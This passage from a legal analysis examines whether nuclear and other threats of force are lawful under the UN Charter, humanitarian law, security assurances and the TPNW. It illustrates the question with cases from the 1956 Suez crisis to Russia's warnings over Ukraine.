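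A better test would be whether a particular government could reasonably recognise itself as the target, given the doctrine, the dispute and the weapons deployed. The fact-finding mission on Georgia used context similarly, and even Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg accept that a state's acts can show whom it is threatening. But Cormier and Hood's more cautious view is defensible as a statement of present law, because states remain divided and no court has ruled on a general doctrine.

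### Reprisals and threats that prevent violence

If their self-defence argument fails, defenders of nuclear retaliation can still argue that if a nuclear reprisal for an enemy's breaches of the laws of war could be lawful, so could a threat to carry one out. Judge Schwebel took this view in 1996, but the Court did not decide whether such reprisals were lawful.

The argument could apply to a threat to retaliate for an illegal nuclear or chemical attack, but not to a threat of first use against an invasion, because an invader may be guilty of aggression and still fight within the laws of war. A reprisal must also be proportionate and aim to stop the enemy's violations, so a promise of massive revenge would not qualify. Additional Protocol I also forbids reprisal attacks on civilians.

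Romana Sadurska offered a broader defence in *Threats of Force* (1988), eight years before the Court's opinion. In Smith's summary, she argued that Article 2(4) exists to prevent instability and abuses of human rights, so a threat breaches it only if it produces results like those of force. She observed that governments tolerate some threats, including those that protect a state's security without violating the target's self-determination and those that vindicate a right another state has denied. She considered nuclear deterrence compatible with the UN's purposes to the extent that it discouraged aggression.

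Sadurska is right that states and international bodies often let threats pass, and most people would prefer a threat that prevents a war to the war itself. Her proviso about self-determination also means she need not approve of a bloodless conquest such as Germany's annexation of Austria in 1938. But Sturchler, whose reply Smith reports, warns against reading silence as approval. A government may keep quiet because it depends on the state making the threat or doesn't want to inflame a crisis.

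Another difficulty is that her test depends on consequences nobody can know when the threat is made. The same warning would be lawful if the other side backed down and unlawful if it refused and war followed. Smith adds that it is notoriously hard to prove that a threat made conflict less likely. Roscini argues that a threat may contribute to international order and still be illegal, and worries that one threat leads to another until fighting breaks out.

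Under the 1996 test, a threat's benefits cannot excuse it, so the test is incompatible with Sadurska's theory as a general account of the law. Her work is more useful for explaining why governments seldom protest against threats they regard as stabilising.

### Whether humanitarian law forbids threats

Burroughs and Smith, writing for the Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy, an American group that opposes nuclear weapons, argue that a doctrine can be illegal even if purely defensive. Burroughs says that using nuclear weapons in typical scenarios would break humanitarian law. He infers that threatening to use them is generally illegal too, partly because the Court said a threat is unlawful if the force would be illegal "for whatever reason". Smith concludes that nuclear threats are always unlawful and that deterrence policies are continuing threats.

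Burroughs's version is easier to defend, because he sets aside what he calls marginal cases. Smith relies on the indiscriminate nature of nuclear weapons, but she doesn't address the standard counterexample of a small weapon used against a warship on the high seas. If such a strike would be lawful, a threat limited to it could be lawful too.

Burroughs's use of "for whatever reason" is also a problem. The Court used the phrase when discussing Article 2(4), which governs when a state may resort to force, not how it fights. If every breach of humanitarian law also breached Article 2(4), a country defending itself against invasion would violate the ban on force whenever its troops used an illegal weapon. It is simpler to rely, as Smith does, on the Court's separate statement that a threat breaks humanitarian law if the envisaged use would.

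Gro Nystuen, writing in a 2014 book on nuclear weapons and international law, denies that this statement has any legal basis. According to Cormier and Hood, she accepts only the two specific bans in Additional Protocol I, one on threatening that there will be no survivors and one on threats of violence whose primary purpose is to spread terror among civilians.

Very few nuclear doctrines would break either rule. Even massive retaliation need not include a promise to kill every enemy soldier. A threat to destroy cities frightens the people who live in them, but a government can say that its purpose is to influence the enemy's leaders. Cormier and Hood hold that terror caused incidentally is not enough. One could reasonably object that such a threat influences leaders by putting their population in danger, so the terror is part of how it works, though this stretches the words "primary purpose".

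The best argument for Nystuen's view is that the drafters would have had little need to mention these two threats if humanitarian law already prohibited all threats to break it. This argument is not decisive, because the two bans may be examples of a general principle, as Burroughs thinks. He supports his view by citing the UN Human Rights Committee, which in 2018 called the threat or use of nuclear weapons "incompatible with respect for the right to life". However, the committee monitors a human rights treaty, and its comments are not binding.

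Cormier and Hood consider the law unsettled. They find no support for the Court's position in the rules of humanitarian law, but note that many commentators have accepted it uncritically and that there is very little state practice either way. Nystuen has the stronger case on the treaty texts alone, but the Court's view has more authority and leads to a more sensible result. Under Nystuen's reading, a government could threaten atrocities as long as it avoided two particular wordings.

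It is also unclear whether either approach covers doctrines that governments publish in peacetime. Cormier and Hood apply humanitarian law only to threats made during an armed conflict and judge deterrence doctrines under the Charter. Burroughs and Smith don't make this distinction. The Court's wording supports Burroughs and Smith, because it refers to the use of weapons that a threat envisages and sets no condition on when the threat is made. Even a doctrine published in peacetime envisages the use of weapons in a war.

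A 2026 opinion piece in Common Dreams, an American progressive news site, describes deterrence as planning and preparation for war crimes. It compares this with the planning of aggressive war for which the Nuremberg tribunal convicted Nazi officials. The comparison is weak, because those officials had planned a war that Germany then fought. Burroughs distinguishes more carefully between preparing to do something illegal and threatening to do it. A government can prepare in secret, but it makes a threat in order to change what someone else does.

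If the Court is right, the legality of a doctrine depends largely on what the weapons are aimed at. The 2022 US review says that the United States does not "purposely threaten civilian populations". Burroughs accepts that this statement, taken at face value, respects the ban on terrorising civilians. The planned strikes could still be unlawful, because an attack on a military target is illegal if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. A missile base in a remote area and a command centre in a capital are both military targets, but a nuclear strike on the command centre would kill far more civilians.

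Weiner's argument from the duty to ensure respect for Additional Protocol I does not apply to the United States, which is not a party to it. He also objects on practical grounds to threats to violate humanitarian law, even by states that are legally free to make them. He doubts that such threats make a country safer, and he warns that they could weaken respect for humanitarian law during a war. Soldiers who have rehearsed an unlawful strike for years may be less likely to question an order to carry it out.

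## Pledges and treaties that forbid nuclear threats by name

The Charter gives states without nuclear weapons limited protection from nuclear threats. Under the 1996 test, a threat to use nuclear weapons against them is unlawful only if the threatened strike would be unlawful, and the Court did not decide whether a state could lawfully carry out such a strike when its survival is at stake. Nearly all non-nuclear states have also given up the right to acquire nuclear weapons by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which does not forbid its nuclear-armed members from threatening them. Since the 1960s, non-nuclear states have been asking for a promise that they will not be threatened.

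### Negative security assurances

A negative security assurance is a nuclear-armed state's pledge not to use, or threaten to use, nuclear weapons against certain states. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states gave the best-known set in April 1995, and the Security Council took note of the pledges "with appreciation" in resolution 984. A month later, a conference that had to decide whether to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely.

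The United States, Britain, France and Russia made almost identical pledges. Each promised not to use nuclear weapons against a non-nuclear member of the treaty unless that state attacked the pledging country, its forces or its allies "in association or alliance with a nuclear-weapon State". None of the four promised not to threaten such use, but China did, without exceptions. China also promised never to use nuclear weapons first.

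The United States extended its pledge to cover threats in 2010. It promised not to "use or threaten to use" nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that comply with their non-proliferation obligations, and it repeated the pledge in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. The 2010 pledge dropped the old exception for attacks made in alliance with a nuclear power, but the new condition may matter more, because the United States decides for itself who complies. American officials said in 2010 that the pledge did not cover Iran or North Korea. Britain adopted a similar formula that year. France's pledge, as President Hollande restated it in 2015, still mentions only use.

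By contrast, Russia's 2024 doctrine covers more than the 1995 exception did. It treats aggression by a non-nuclear state as a joint attack if a nuclear-armed state takes part in it or supports it, and "support" could include supplying weapons.

Governments and lawyers disagree about whether the assurances are legally binding. In the *Nuclear Tests* cases of 1974, the International Court of Justice held that a state can bind itself by a public declaration if it intends to be bound, and that France had done so by announcing an end to its atmospheric tests. The 1995 pledges were formal and public, and the governments that made them wanted other states to give up something in return. But American officials have generally described theirs as political, and the United States rewrote its pledge in 2010 without asking anyone's consent. Non-aligned states want a treaty instead. The Conference on Disarmament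 in Geneva, which works by consensus, has had the subject on its agenda since 1979 but has not produced a treaty.

Whether the 1995 pledges are binding also affects the legality of threats. If they are binding, a strike that broke one would be illegal, and under the 1996 test so would a threat to carry it out, even though four of the five pledges do not mention threats. If they are only policy, a threat that contradicts them would break a promise, but its legality would still depend on the Charter and humanitarian law.

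### Protocols to the nuclear-weapon-free zones

The promise is clearly binding when a nuclear-armed state makes it in a treaty. States in five regions have agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of their territory, and each zone treaty has a protocol in which the nuclear-weapon states promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the treaty's members. The table shows the position in mid-2025.

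| Zone and treaty | Ratified the pledge | Not ratified |
|---|---|---|
| Latin America and the Caribbean (Tlatelolco, 1967) | All five | None |
| South Pacific (Rarotonga, 1985) | Britain, China, France, Russia | United States (signed 1996) |
| Southeast Asia (Bangkok, 1995) | None | All five (none had signed) |
| Africa (Pelindaba, 1996) | Britain, China, France, Russia | United States (signed 1996) |
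| Central Asia (Semipalatinsk, 2006) | Britain, China, France, Russia | United States (signed 2014) |

India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan are not parties to any of these protocols. President Obama asked the Senate to approve the three that the United States had signed, but the Senate has not done so.

The Bangkok protocol is broader than the others because it forbids the use or threat of nuclear weapons anywhere within the zone, as well as against its members. The zone includes their continental shelves and exclusive economic zones, so a submarine in those waters could not lawfully fire a nuclear weapon at a target thousands of kilometres away. China has said it is willing to sign.

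Several nuclear powers attached declarations that restore the exceptions in their unilateral pledges. When Britain ratified the African protocol, it made an exception for attacks carried out in alliance with a nuclear-weapon state. On the day the United States signed, an American official said the protocol would not limit the country's options if a zone member attacked it with weapons of mass destruction. If such a declaration is valid, the protocol forbids threats in general but permits them in the situation where a government would be most likely to make one.

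Nuclear-armed states have accepted legal bans on nuclear threats in protocols to nuclear-weapon-free zone treaties, but mainly for regions where they had little reason to make such threats. No such zone covers Europe, the Middle East, South Asia or the Korean peninsula.

### The Budapest Memorandum

Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads on its territory when the Soviet Union broke up, although Moscow kept operational control. Ukraine agreed to send them to Russia and join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In return, Russia, Britain and the United States signed a memorandum with it in Budapest on 5 December 1994. Ukraine had wanted guarantees, but the Americans insisted on the English word "assurances" because to them a guarantee implied a duty to send troops.

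The signatories promised to respect Ukraine's existing borders and reaffirmed their duty to refrain from the threat or use of force against it. In a separate paragraph they repeated the usual assurance, which covered the use of nuclear weapons but did not mention threats to use them. They also promised to seek immediate Security Council action, which Russia could veto, if Ukraine became the victim of aggression, or of a threat of aggression, "in which nuclear weapons are used".

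Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014. Ukraine called for consultations under the memorandum, and the other signatories met in Paris. The Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, was in the city but did not attend. He later claimed that Russia had promised only not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, but in the memorandum Russia had also promised to respect Ukraine's borders and refrain from force. Russia invaded the rest of the country in 2022 and issued nuclear warnings to outside powers.

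The signatories never agreed on the memorandum's legal status. The American embassy in Minsk wrote in 2013 that the parallel memorandum with Belarus was not legally binding, while Ukraine registered its own with the United Nations as a treaty in 2014. The disagreement made little practical difference, because the Charter already prohibited Russia from invading. On the memorandum's thirtieth anniversary, Ukraine's foreign ministry called it a monument to short-sightedness and asked to join NATO, preferring an alliance with a nuclear deterrent to the written promises Ukraine had relied on.

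### General Comment 36

In 2018, the UN Human Rights Committee wrote in General Comment 36 that the threat or use of nuclear weapons is incompatible with the right to life under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and "may amount to a crime under international law". Eight of the nine nuclear-armed states are parties to the Covenant. The ninth, China, has signed but not ratified it.

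The International Court of Justice said in 2010 that it gives "great weight" to the committee's interpretations, even though they are not binding. But the committee relied on the indiscriminate effects of nuclear weapons, which explains only why using them would violate the right to life. It did not explain how a threat deprives anyone of life if nobody carries it out. This omission is awkward because in 1993 the committee refused to hear a complaint by more than 6,000 Dutch citizens about the planned deployment of cruise missiles, saying that the preparations did not put them in present or imminent danger of losing their lives.

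### The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons

By 2017 many governments had given up waiting for the nuclear powers, so they negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) at the United Nations without them. They adopted it that July with 122 states in favour, as Kawasaki (2026), a Japanese disarmament campaigner, recounts in *核兵器禁止条約の第1回再検討会議が開かれます*. The treaty came into force in January 2021. Under Article 1(1)(d), each party undertakes "never under any circumstances" to "use or threaten to use nuclear weapons". The treaty also bans developing, testing, making and possessing them. It allows no reservations, so a party cannot attach an exception like the one Britain attached to the African protocol.

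The first draft of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in May 2017, banned use but not threats, like the Chemical Weapons Convention. Some delegations thought an explicit ban on threats was unnecessary because the Charter already covered them, and feared that adding one would suggest nuclear threats had been lawful until then. Others wanted the ban because deterrence consists of a threat, and a treaty that did not mention threats would leave out what nuclear-armed states mainly do with their weapons. The final treaty bans threats, and its preamble recalls the Charter's own ban, which partly addresses the fear that earlier threats would seem lawful.

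The negotiators did not define "threaten". This matters less than it does under Article 2(4), because the treaty also forbids its parties to possess nuclear weapons, so nobody needs to decide whether an arsenal amounts to a threat.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) bans nuclear threats even in self-defence. The usual objection to such bans, that they stop a state from announcing a defence it may lawfully mount, does not apply here because parties to the treaty have already agreed never to use nuclear weapons. A party may still warn a neighbour that it will resist with conventional weapons.

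### Relying on an ally's weapons

The treaty forbids parties to host another state's nuclear weapons or to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to do what it prohibits. It does not mention alliances or the "nuclear umbrella", the informal name for a state's promise to protect an ally with its nuclear weapons.

A state can join the treaty and remain allied with a nuclear-armed state. The Philippines is a party and has a mutual defence treaty with the United States, and Kazakhstan is a party and belongs to a military alliance led by Russia. It is harder for a party to justify asking its ally to threaten nuclear retaliation on its behalf. A country whose ally extends protection unasked might be able to argue that it merely benefits from the threat and does nothing to encourage it. That argument is hard to make for NATO members, which jointly adopt documents that describe nuclear forces as essential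 to their security and, in some cases, train pilots to deliver American bombs. A NATO member that joined the treaty would at least have to dissociate itself from those documents and stop taking part in nuclear planning. It would not have to leave NATO, because the North Atlantic Treaty does not mention nuclear weapons.

Germany told the TPNW's members in 2022 that joining the treaty would conflict with its NATO obligations, including nuclear deterrence. Japan, which relies on American nuclear weapons for protection, decided not to attend the 2026 conference even as an observer, according to Jiji Press' *核禁条約、初の再検討会議開幕*.

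### The members' meetings

The parties first met in Vienna in June 2022, four months after Russia invaded Ukraine. In their declaration they condemned "any and all nuclear threats, whether they be explicit or implicit", whatever the circumstances. Some observers criticised them for not naming Russia. The wording covers every nuclear-armed state, as most of the parties probably intended.

The treaty's parties also declared that any use or threat of use of nuclear weapons violates international law, including the Charter. This goes well beyond the 1996 opinion. The parties can decide what their own treaty means, but they are a minority of the Charter's members and cannot settle the Charter's meaning for everyone else. Their declaration is better evidence of what those governments believe the law to be, which counts towards a customary rule but is not enough to create one.

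The parties took up deterrence more directly at later meetings. The agenda of their 2025 meeting included a consultative process on the security concerns of states under the treaty (United Nations, 2025). The process is based on the idea that nuclear war also threatens the security of states without nuclear weapons, since fallout and famine would reach them.

The first Review Conference opened in New York on 30 November 2026. The treaty then had 75 parties and 26 further signatories, together a majority of the world's states, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban faces first test of progress amid rising risks* (2026) noted that none of the nine nuclear-armed states was among them. South Africa presided. It had built nuclear weapons under apartheid and then dismantled them.

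Speakers addressed deterrence directly. The conference's president, Xolisa Mabhongo, said it "defies credibility" that states could keep nuclear weapons forever without any going off by design or accident. Setsuko Thurlow, who survived the bombing of Hiroshima as a girl, called deterrence "utter insanity, illusion and delusion" in a speech quoted in Jiji Press' *Hibakusha Calls for Continued Efforts for N-Arms Abolition*. Mabhongo's argument is more useful against a defender of deterrence, who can accept that the threat may work for a long time but must still explain what happens when it fails.

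Much of the agenda concerned other matters, such as helping victims of nuclear tests and cleaning up contaminated land. Delegates also raised the growing role of nuclear deterrence, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*. The conference was due to close on 4 December with a plan for the next five years, which can commit only the treaty's members.

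### NATO's answer and the G20's wording

NATO's members rejected "any attempt to delegitimise nuclear deterrence" in their *North Atlantic Council statement on the occasion of the 11th review conference* (2026), issued on 21 April before that year's review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They maintained that the TPNW does not change their legal obligations and said the purpose of the alliance's nuclear capability is to "preserve peace, prevent coercion, and deter aggression".

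The allies are right that the TPNW does not bind them, since a treaty does not bind states that have not joined it. They also have a reason to keep repeating their statement, because a state that objects consistently while a customary rule is forming can usually avoid being bound by it. But the Charter and humanitarian law already bind the allies, and the TPNW does not change those obligations, so an ally's nuclear threat could be illegal even without the TPNW.

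If nuclear deterrence keeps the peace, governments have a serious reason to stay out of the TPNW, because a state that gives up an effective deterrent may be attacked. But that effect would not make an otherwise illegal threat legal under the 1996 test.

In the same statement the allies accused Russia of "irresponsibly threatening nuclear rhetoric". NATO assistant secretary general Boris Ruge explained the difference in an interview reported in The Straits Times' *NATO criticises Russian and Chinese nuclear stances, urges cooperation with US*: "We're a defensive alliance. We don't brandish our nuclear weapons." The Brussels Times' *NATO defends nuclear deterrence as arms control hopes face 'grave challenges'* reports that he accused Moscow of "coercive nuclear signalling" at the review conference.

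Only one of Ruge's two distinctions is of much legal use. How loudly a government talks about its weapons has little bearing on legality, since a quiet threat can be just as credible. Whether it would use them to defend itself or to shield an invasion matters a great deal, and on that point NATO's complaint fits the Charter. The TPNW makes neither distinction and forbids both sides' threats equally.

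The G20's leaders seemed to move closer to the TPNW's position in November 2022, when they declared in Bali that "the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons is inadmissible". Six G20 members have nuclear weapons: Britain, China, France, India, Russia and the United States. Read literally, this makes the defence policy of all six inadmissible, yet none of them gave up nuclear deterrence afterwards. They must have understood "threat" to exclude their own deterrence, or "inadmissible" to mean something weaker than illegal. Getting Russia to agree to a criticism widely aimed at it was a diplomatic success, but the declaration is poor evidence that nuclear powers accept a general ban.

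### The failed review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Non-nuclear states can press the five recognised nuclear powers directly through the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because both groups belong to it. Its members met in New York for four weeks in April and May 2026. An early draft of the final document called on all nuclear-weapon states to declare that they would not use nuclear weapons first, according to *President of the NPT Review Conference responds to push for NFU* (2026), by the campaign group Salisbury CND. China and the non-aligned states had promoted the idea.

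Negotiators then cut the text back. The section on disarmament changed most, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*, though the fourth revision still mentioned the TPNW and the principle that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Negotiators removed a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START, their expired treaty limiting strategic weapons, and an expression of concern about North Korea's programme, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

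On 22 May the president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced that there was no consensus even on this text and did not put it forward for adoption. The United States and Iran had disagreed over a line saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, as Thomas (2026) relayed in *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 9*, but this may not have been the only obstacle. It was the third review in a row to end without consensus, after 2015 and 2022. The treaty remains in force, and Việt Nam News' *11th NPT Review Conference under Việt Nam’s presidency concludes* (2026) puts the next review cycle in 2031.

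A final document could have recorded that the nuclear powers accepted a no-first-use commitment as a goal, and non-nuclear states could have quoted that back to them, but it would not have created a binding ban on threats. Its value would have come from being adopted by consensus, a rule that also allowed any single government to block it.

### What a ban achieves from outside

The TPNW has the strictest rule on nuclear threats, but the states it binds have no nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers have accepted narrower rules, mostly with exceptions. This is what one would expect when joining is voluntary. Counting violations cannot show whether the TPNW's ban works, because its parties would almost certainly have made no nuclear threats without it.

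Any effect the treaty has must be indirect. It could work through allies, since a nuclear power's promise to protect another country is worth less politically if that country's voters come to see the threat behind it as illegitimate. NATO's objection to "delegitimising" deterrence suggests that its members take this possibility seriously, though no NATO government has joined so far. The treaty could also contribute to customary law, but progress there is also slight. In 1996 the Court already knew that most states wanted a ban, and found that continued adherence to deterrence stood in the way of a customary rule. The treaty has made the majority's view more formal without reducing the number of nuclear-armed states that disagree.

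There is little sign that those states have changed their behaviour. At the opening of the Review Conference, the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said that nuclear weapons were "increasingly prominent" in security doctrines and political rhetoric, as quoted in Africanews' *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament* (2026). This does not prove the treaty useless, because the war in Ukraine and the collapse of arms control would have pushed governments in that direction anyway, and nobody can observe what they would have said without the treaty.

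The ban makes nuclear threats simpler to condemn, because a party can do so immediately, without working out who started the war, what the target would be or whether the strike would be proportionate. Governments that accept some nuclear threats have to answer those questions each time, and they tend to reach conclusions that favour their friends.

A nuclear-armed state that joined the TPNW alone would give up its threat while its rivals kept theirs. Since 1982, India has sponsored a yearly General Assembly resolution calling for a convention against the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons under any circumstances, yet it stayed away from the TPNW negotiations and kept its doctrine of massive retaliation. India may be insincere, but its position is coherent if it would accept a ban only when Pakistan and China did too. All three would then need a way to check that none of them had secretly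 kept weapons. Kawasaki reports that the TPNW's members are already discussing how to verify the dismantling of an arsenal in case a nuclear-armed state joins.

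## What happened when states threatened force

A government that receives an unlawful threat has several legal responses, most of them weak. Seven cases between 1956 and 2026 show which responses governments and the UN have used, and what became of the threats.

### The legal responses to a threat

The Security Council has the strongest powers and can use them before any fighting starts, but any permanent member can veto their use.

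When a veto keeps the Security Council from acting, the General Assembly can take up the matter under the 1950 Uniting for Peace resolution. The Council can call the Assembly into emergency session by a procedural vote, which cannot be vetoed. The Assembly can then condemn the threat and recommend sanctions, though no state has to follow its recommendations. It can also ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, as it did for the Court's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. Such a request does not require the consent of the state whose conduct is in question.

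The International Court of Justice can decide a lawsuit between states only if they consent to its jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of that jurisdiction in the 1980s, during its dispute with Nicaragua. Of the five permanent members of the Security Council, only Britain still accepts it in advance, with reservations.

The target can also take countermeasures, such as suspending trade concessions it owes the threatening state until the threat ends. These must be proportionate and may not involve force. Alberto Alemanno, a professor of EU law, considered this option for Denmark in Verfassungsblog's *Greenland and US Annexation Threats* (2026), but left open whether economic countermeasures against the United States would be compatible with World Trade Organization rules. Countermeasures suit large economies better than small ones, since a small country that cuts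 its trade with a large one usually hurts itself more than it hurts the other.

If the target has signed a treaty under threat, it can argue that the treaty is void. Other states can help by refusing to recognise territory gained through threats, or by denying the threatening state the use of their bases.

### Why a threat does not justify striking first

Article 51 allows self-defence only against an armed attack, and a threat is not one. Some lawyers would let a state strike just before an attack lands, but only under strict conditions. In Just Security's *Expert Q&A* (2026), the American lawyers Michael Schmitt, Tess Bridgeman and Ryan Goodman explain that the attack must be imminent and force must be the only way to deal with it. An attack is imminent only if the other side has both the means to launch it and a clear intention to do so. The lawyers add that failed negotiations do not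 by themselves make force necessary.

A threat can be evidence that a state intends to attack, particularly when its troops are already in position, but governments often make threats they never carry out. In 2017 the United States and North Korea each threatened to destroy the other. If threats alone justified force, both would have had a legal ground to attack first and a reason to do so before the other did.

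The rule puts the target at a disadvantage, because it may have to wait while its opponent chooses when to strike. In the meantime, the target can mobilise its forces, call on allies and announce that it will defend itself.

### Soviet letters over Suez

Israel invaded Egypt on 29 October 1956 under a secret agreement with Britain and France, which wanted to regain control of the Suez Canal. The next day Britain and France gave Egypt and Israel twelve hours to pull back from the canal, and demanded that Egypt let British and French troops occupy positions along it. Egypt refused, and Britain and France began bombing its airfields.

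On 5 November the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, wrote to all three attackers. He asked the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, what position Britain would be in if stronger states with modern weapons attacked it, and mentioned rockets. He told Israel that its conduct put its existence as a state in question. Cormier and Hood cite the episode as an example of a "specific and tangible" nuclear threat. Bulganin was specific about the targets, but much vaguer about what the Soviet Union would do.

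The 1996 test did not yet exist, but it is easy to apply. Egypt was under armed attack, so another state could lawfully have defended it at its request. But rocket attacks on British cities would have gone far beyond what was needed to get foreign troops out of Egypt. If Eden was right that his cities were being threatened, the threat was unlawful.

In the Security Council, Britain and France vetoed calls for a ceasefire, so the Council called the first emergency session of the General Assembly. In response to the invasion, the Assembly demanded a ceasefire on 2 November by 64 votes to 5, and then created a UN peacekeeping force. Its resolutions on the crisis did not condemn the Soviet letters, which came after the ceasefire vote.

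Britain announced a ceasefire the day after Bulganin wrote, but historians generally give more weight to Britain's financial trouble than to his letters. The pound was under severe pressure, and the United States would not support the loan Britain needed until the fighting stopped. If they are right, Britain yielded mainly to an economic threat, which Article 2(4) does not cover.

### Iraqi troops near Kuwait

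In October 1994, three and a half years after a coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, Iraq again moved troops towards the Kuwaiti border. Kuwait complained to the Security Council on 6 October, and the United States began sending forces to the Gulf. On 10 October Iraq told the Council that it had decided to withdraw the troops.

The UN Security Council still voted unanimously on 15 October to adopt *Resolution 949* (1994), in which it condemned the deployments and demanded that Iraq complete the withdrawal. It also ordered Iraq not to send the units south again, otherwise strengthen its forces there, or use its military "in a hostile or provocative manner" to threaten its neighbours. President Clinton said in his *Statement on United Nations Security Council Action on Iraq* (1994) that the vote showed "such threats are unacceptable".

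This is the clearest example among the seven of the Council dealing with a threat as such. Iraqi troops had not crossed the border, yet the Council restricted where Iraq could station its army within its own country. The Council had no ultimatum to quote, so it condemned the troop movements themselves.

This case is a poor guide to others. Iraq had no veto, and all five permanent members had supported the terms of the 1991 ceasefire, which the Council recalled in the resolution. Iraq had also invaded the same neighbour four years earlier, so few governments were inclined to believe that the troops were on a routine exercise. The Council relied on its power to deal with threats to peace and did not find that Iraq had broken Article 2(4), so the resolution is a better precedent for the Council's powers than for the meaning of the article.

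The resolution cannot have caused Iraq's decision to withdraw, which came five days earlier. The arrival of American forces is a more likely cause, and it was itself a warning that Iraq would meet force if it crossed the border. The Council may have had more influence on Iraq's recognition of Kuwait's sovereignty and borders in November, since it had insisted in the resolution that Iraq formally commit to respecting both.

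### NATO's threats over Kosovo

Yugoslav forces were fighting ethnic Albanian rebels in Kosovo in 1998 and had driven large numbers of civilians from their homes. In September the Security Council demanded a ceasefire and said it would consider further measures if Yugoslavia did not comply. It did not authorise force, and Russia made clear it would oppose authorising it. On 13 October NATO approved orders for air strikes that could begin within about four days unless President Slobodan Milošević complied.

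NATO's threat fit Brownlie's definition better than most, because the alliance had named the target, the demand, the means and the date. The legal objection was that Yugoslavia had attacked no NATO member and the Security Council had not approved the use of force. Bruno Simma, a German lawyer who later became a judge of the International Court of Justice, argued in 1999 that the threats breached the Charter, though he thought NATO's conduct came very close to being legal.

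NATO governments pointed to the Council's demands and to the humanitarian emergency. The humanitarian argument assumes that a state may use force to stop atrocities in another country, which most governments do not accept. Britain accepts it under strict conditions, but Just Security still described that position as an outlier in 2026.

Milošević agreed to withdraw some of his forces and admit about 2,000 unarmed observers. On 24 October the Security Council endorsed these agreements, with Russia and China abstaining. It thus approved a settlement that Yugoslavia had accepted because of threats the Council had never authorised. Yugoslavia might have argued that the agreements were void, but it is hard to imagine anyone upholding that claim once the Council had endorsed them.

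The settlement soon broke down. NATO repeated its threat in January 1999 while pressing for a political agreement, and this time Yugoslavia refused to sign. The alliance began bombing on 24 March. Two days later, Russia proposed that the Council demand an end to the bombing, but only three of the fifteen members voted in favour. The campaign lasted 78 days, after which Yugoslav forces left Kosovo.

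Yugoslavia then sued ten NATO countries at the International Court of Justice. The Court dismissed two of the cases almost immediately and the other eight in 2004, all for lack of jurisdiction. It never decided whether the threats or the bombing were lawful.

### American signals to North Korea

After North Korea tested a nuclear device in January 2016, the United States flew a nuclear-capable B-52 bomber over South Korea with fighter escorts. It described the flight as a response to "recent provocative action by North Korea". Cormier and Hood conclude that this was an illegal threat to use nuclear weapons if the tests continued. They argue that defending South Korea could not justify the threat, because a nuclear test is not an armed attack and this one did not show that an attack was imminent.

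Their conclusion about self-defence is sound if the flight meant "stop testing or we may strike", but that meaning is less certain than they suggest. A B-52 can also carry conventional bombs, and a single flight over an ally's territory could equally have meant that the United States would defend South Korea if the North attacked it. A judge who accepted that reading would have to find the flight lawful. The International Court of Justice declined to find a threat in much larger exercises near Nicaragua.

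President Trump was more explicit in 2017. He promised "fire and fury" if North Korea made further threats, and told the General Assembly that the United States would "totally destroy" the country if forced to defend itself or its allies. The first statement threatened force in response to words, which can never justify it. The second threatened force only in defense, but destroying a whole country could hardly be proportionate. North Korea threatened to fire missiles into the waters around Guam, an American territory. In January 2018 the two leaders boasted about the size of their nuclear "buttons", which frightened many people but involved no demand.

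During this period, the Security Council repeatedly imposed sanctions on North Korea for its nuclear and missile tests, but took no action on North Korea's repeated complaints about American and South Korean military exercises.

The American threats at first failed to stop North Korea's nuclear tests. North Korea carried out two more in the twenty months after the bomber flight, including its largest. It then paused testing, and Trump met Kim Jong Un in Singapore in June 2018, but North Korea kept its weapons. Threats, sanctions, South Korean diplomacy and the completion of North Korea's own test programme all happened at about the same time, and each could help to explain the pause.

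### Russia's nuclear warnings

On the day Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, President Putin warned outside powers of "ominous consequences" if they attacked Russia. Three days later he ordered his nuclear forces onto higher alert. On 21 September he said that Russia would use "all weapon systems available" to protect its territorial integrity and that this was not a bluff. Nine days later he announced the annexation of four Ukrainian regions.

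Cormier and Hood find Putin's February warning to NATO unlawful, but they reach no verdict on his September statement where it concerned Ukraine. They judge wartime threats by humanitarian law, and Putin said too little about targets or weapons for them to apply it. President Truman's statement in November 1950 that the steps he might take in Korea included "every weapon we have" presents the same difficulty. Their caution is reasonable under humanitarian law, but the September threat violated the Charter whatever its targets, because annexing Ukrainian land could not give Russia a right of self-defence there.

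Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution on its invasion of Ukraine on 25 February 2022. The Council again called an emergency session of the General Assembly, which on 2 March adopted a resolution demanding that Russia withdraw, by 141 votes to 5 with 35 abstentions. In the preamble, the Assembly also condemned Russia's decision to raise the readiness of its nuclear forces. This was an unusually direct response to a nuclear signal, but it was not binding.

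Ukraine also sued Russia at the International Court of Justice. Russia had not accepted the Court's jurisdiction over disputes about the use of force, so Ukraine brought the case under the Genocide Convention, which both states had joined. Ukraine disputed Russia's claim that it had invaded to stop a genocide. The case did not cover Russia's nuclear warnings. In March 2022 the Court ordered Russia to suspend its military operations, but Russia ignored the order.

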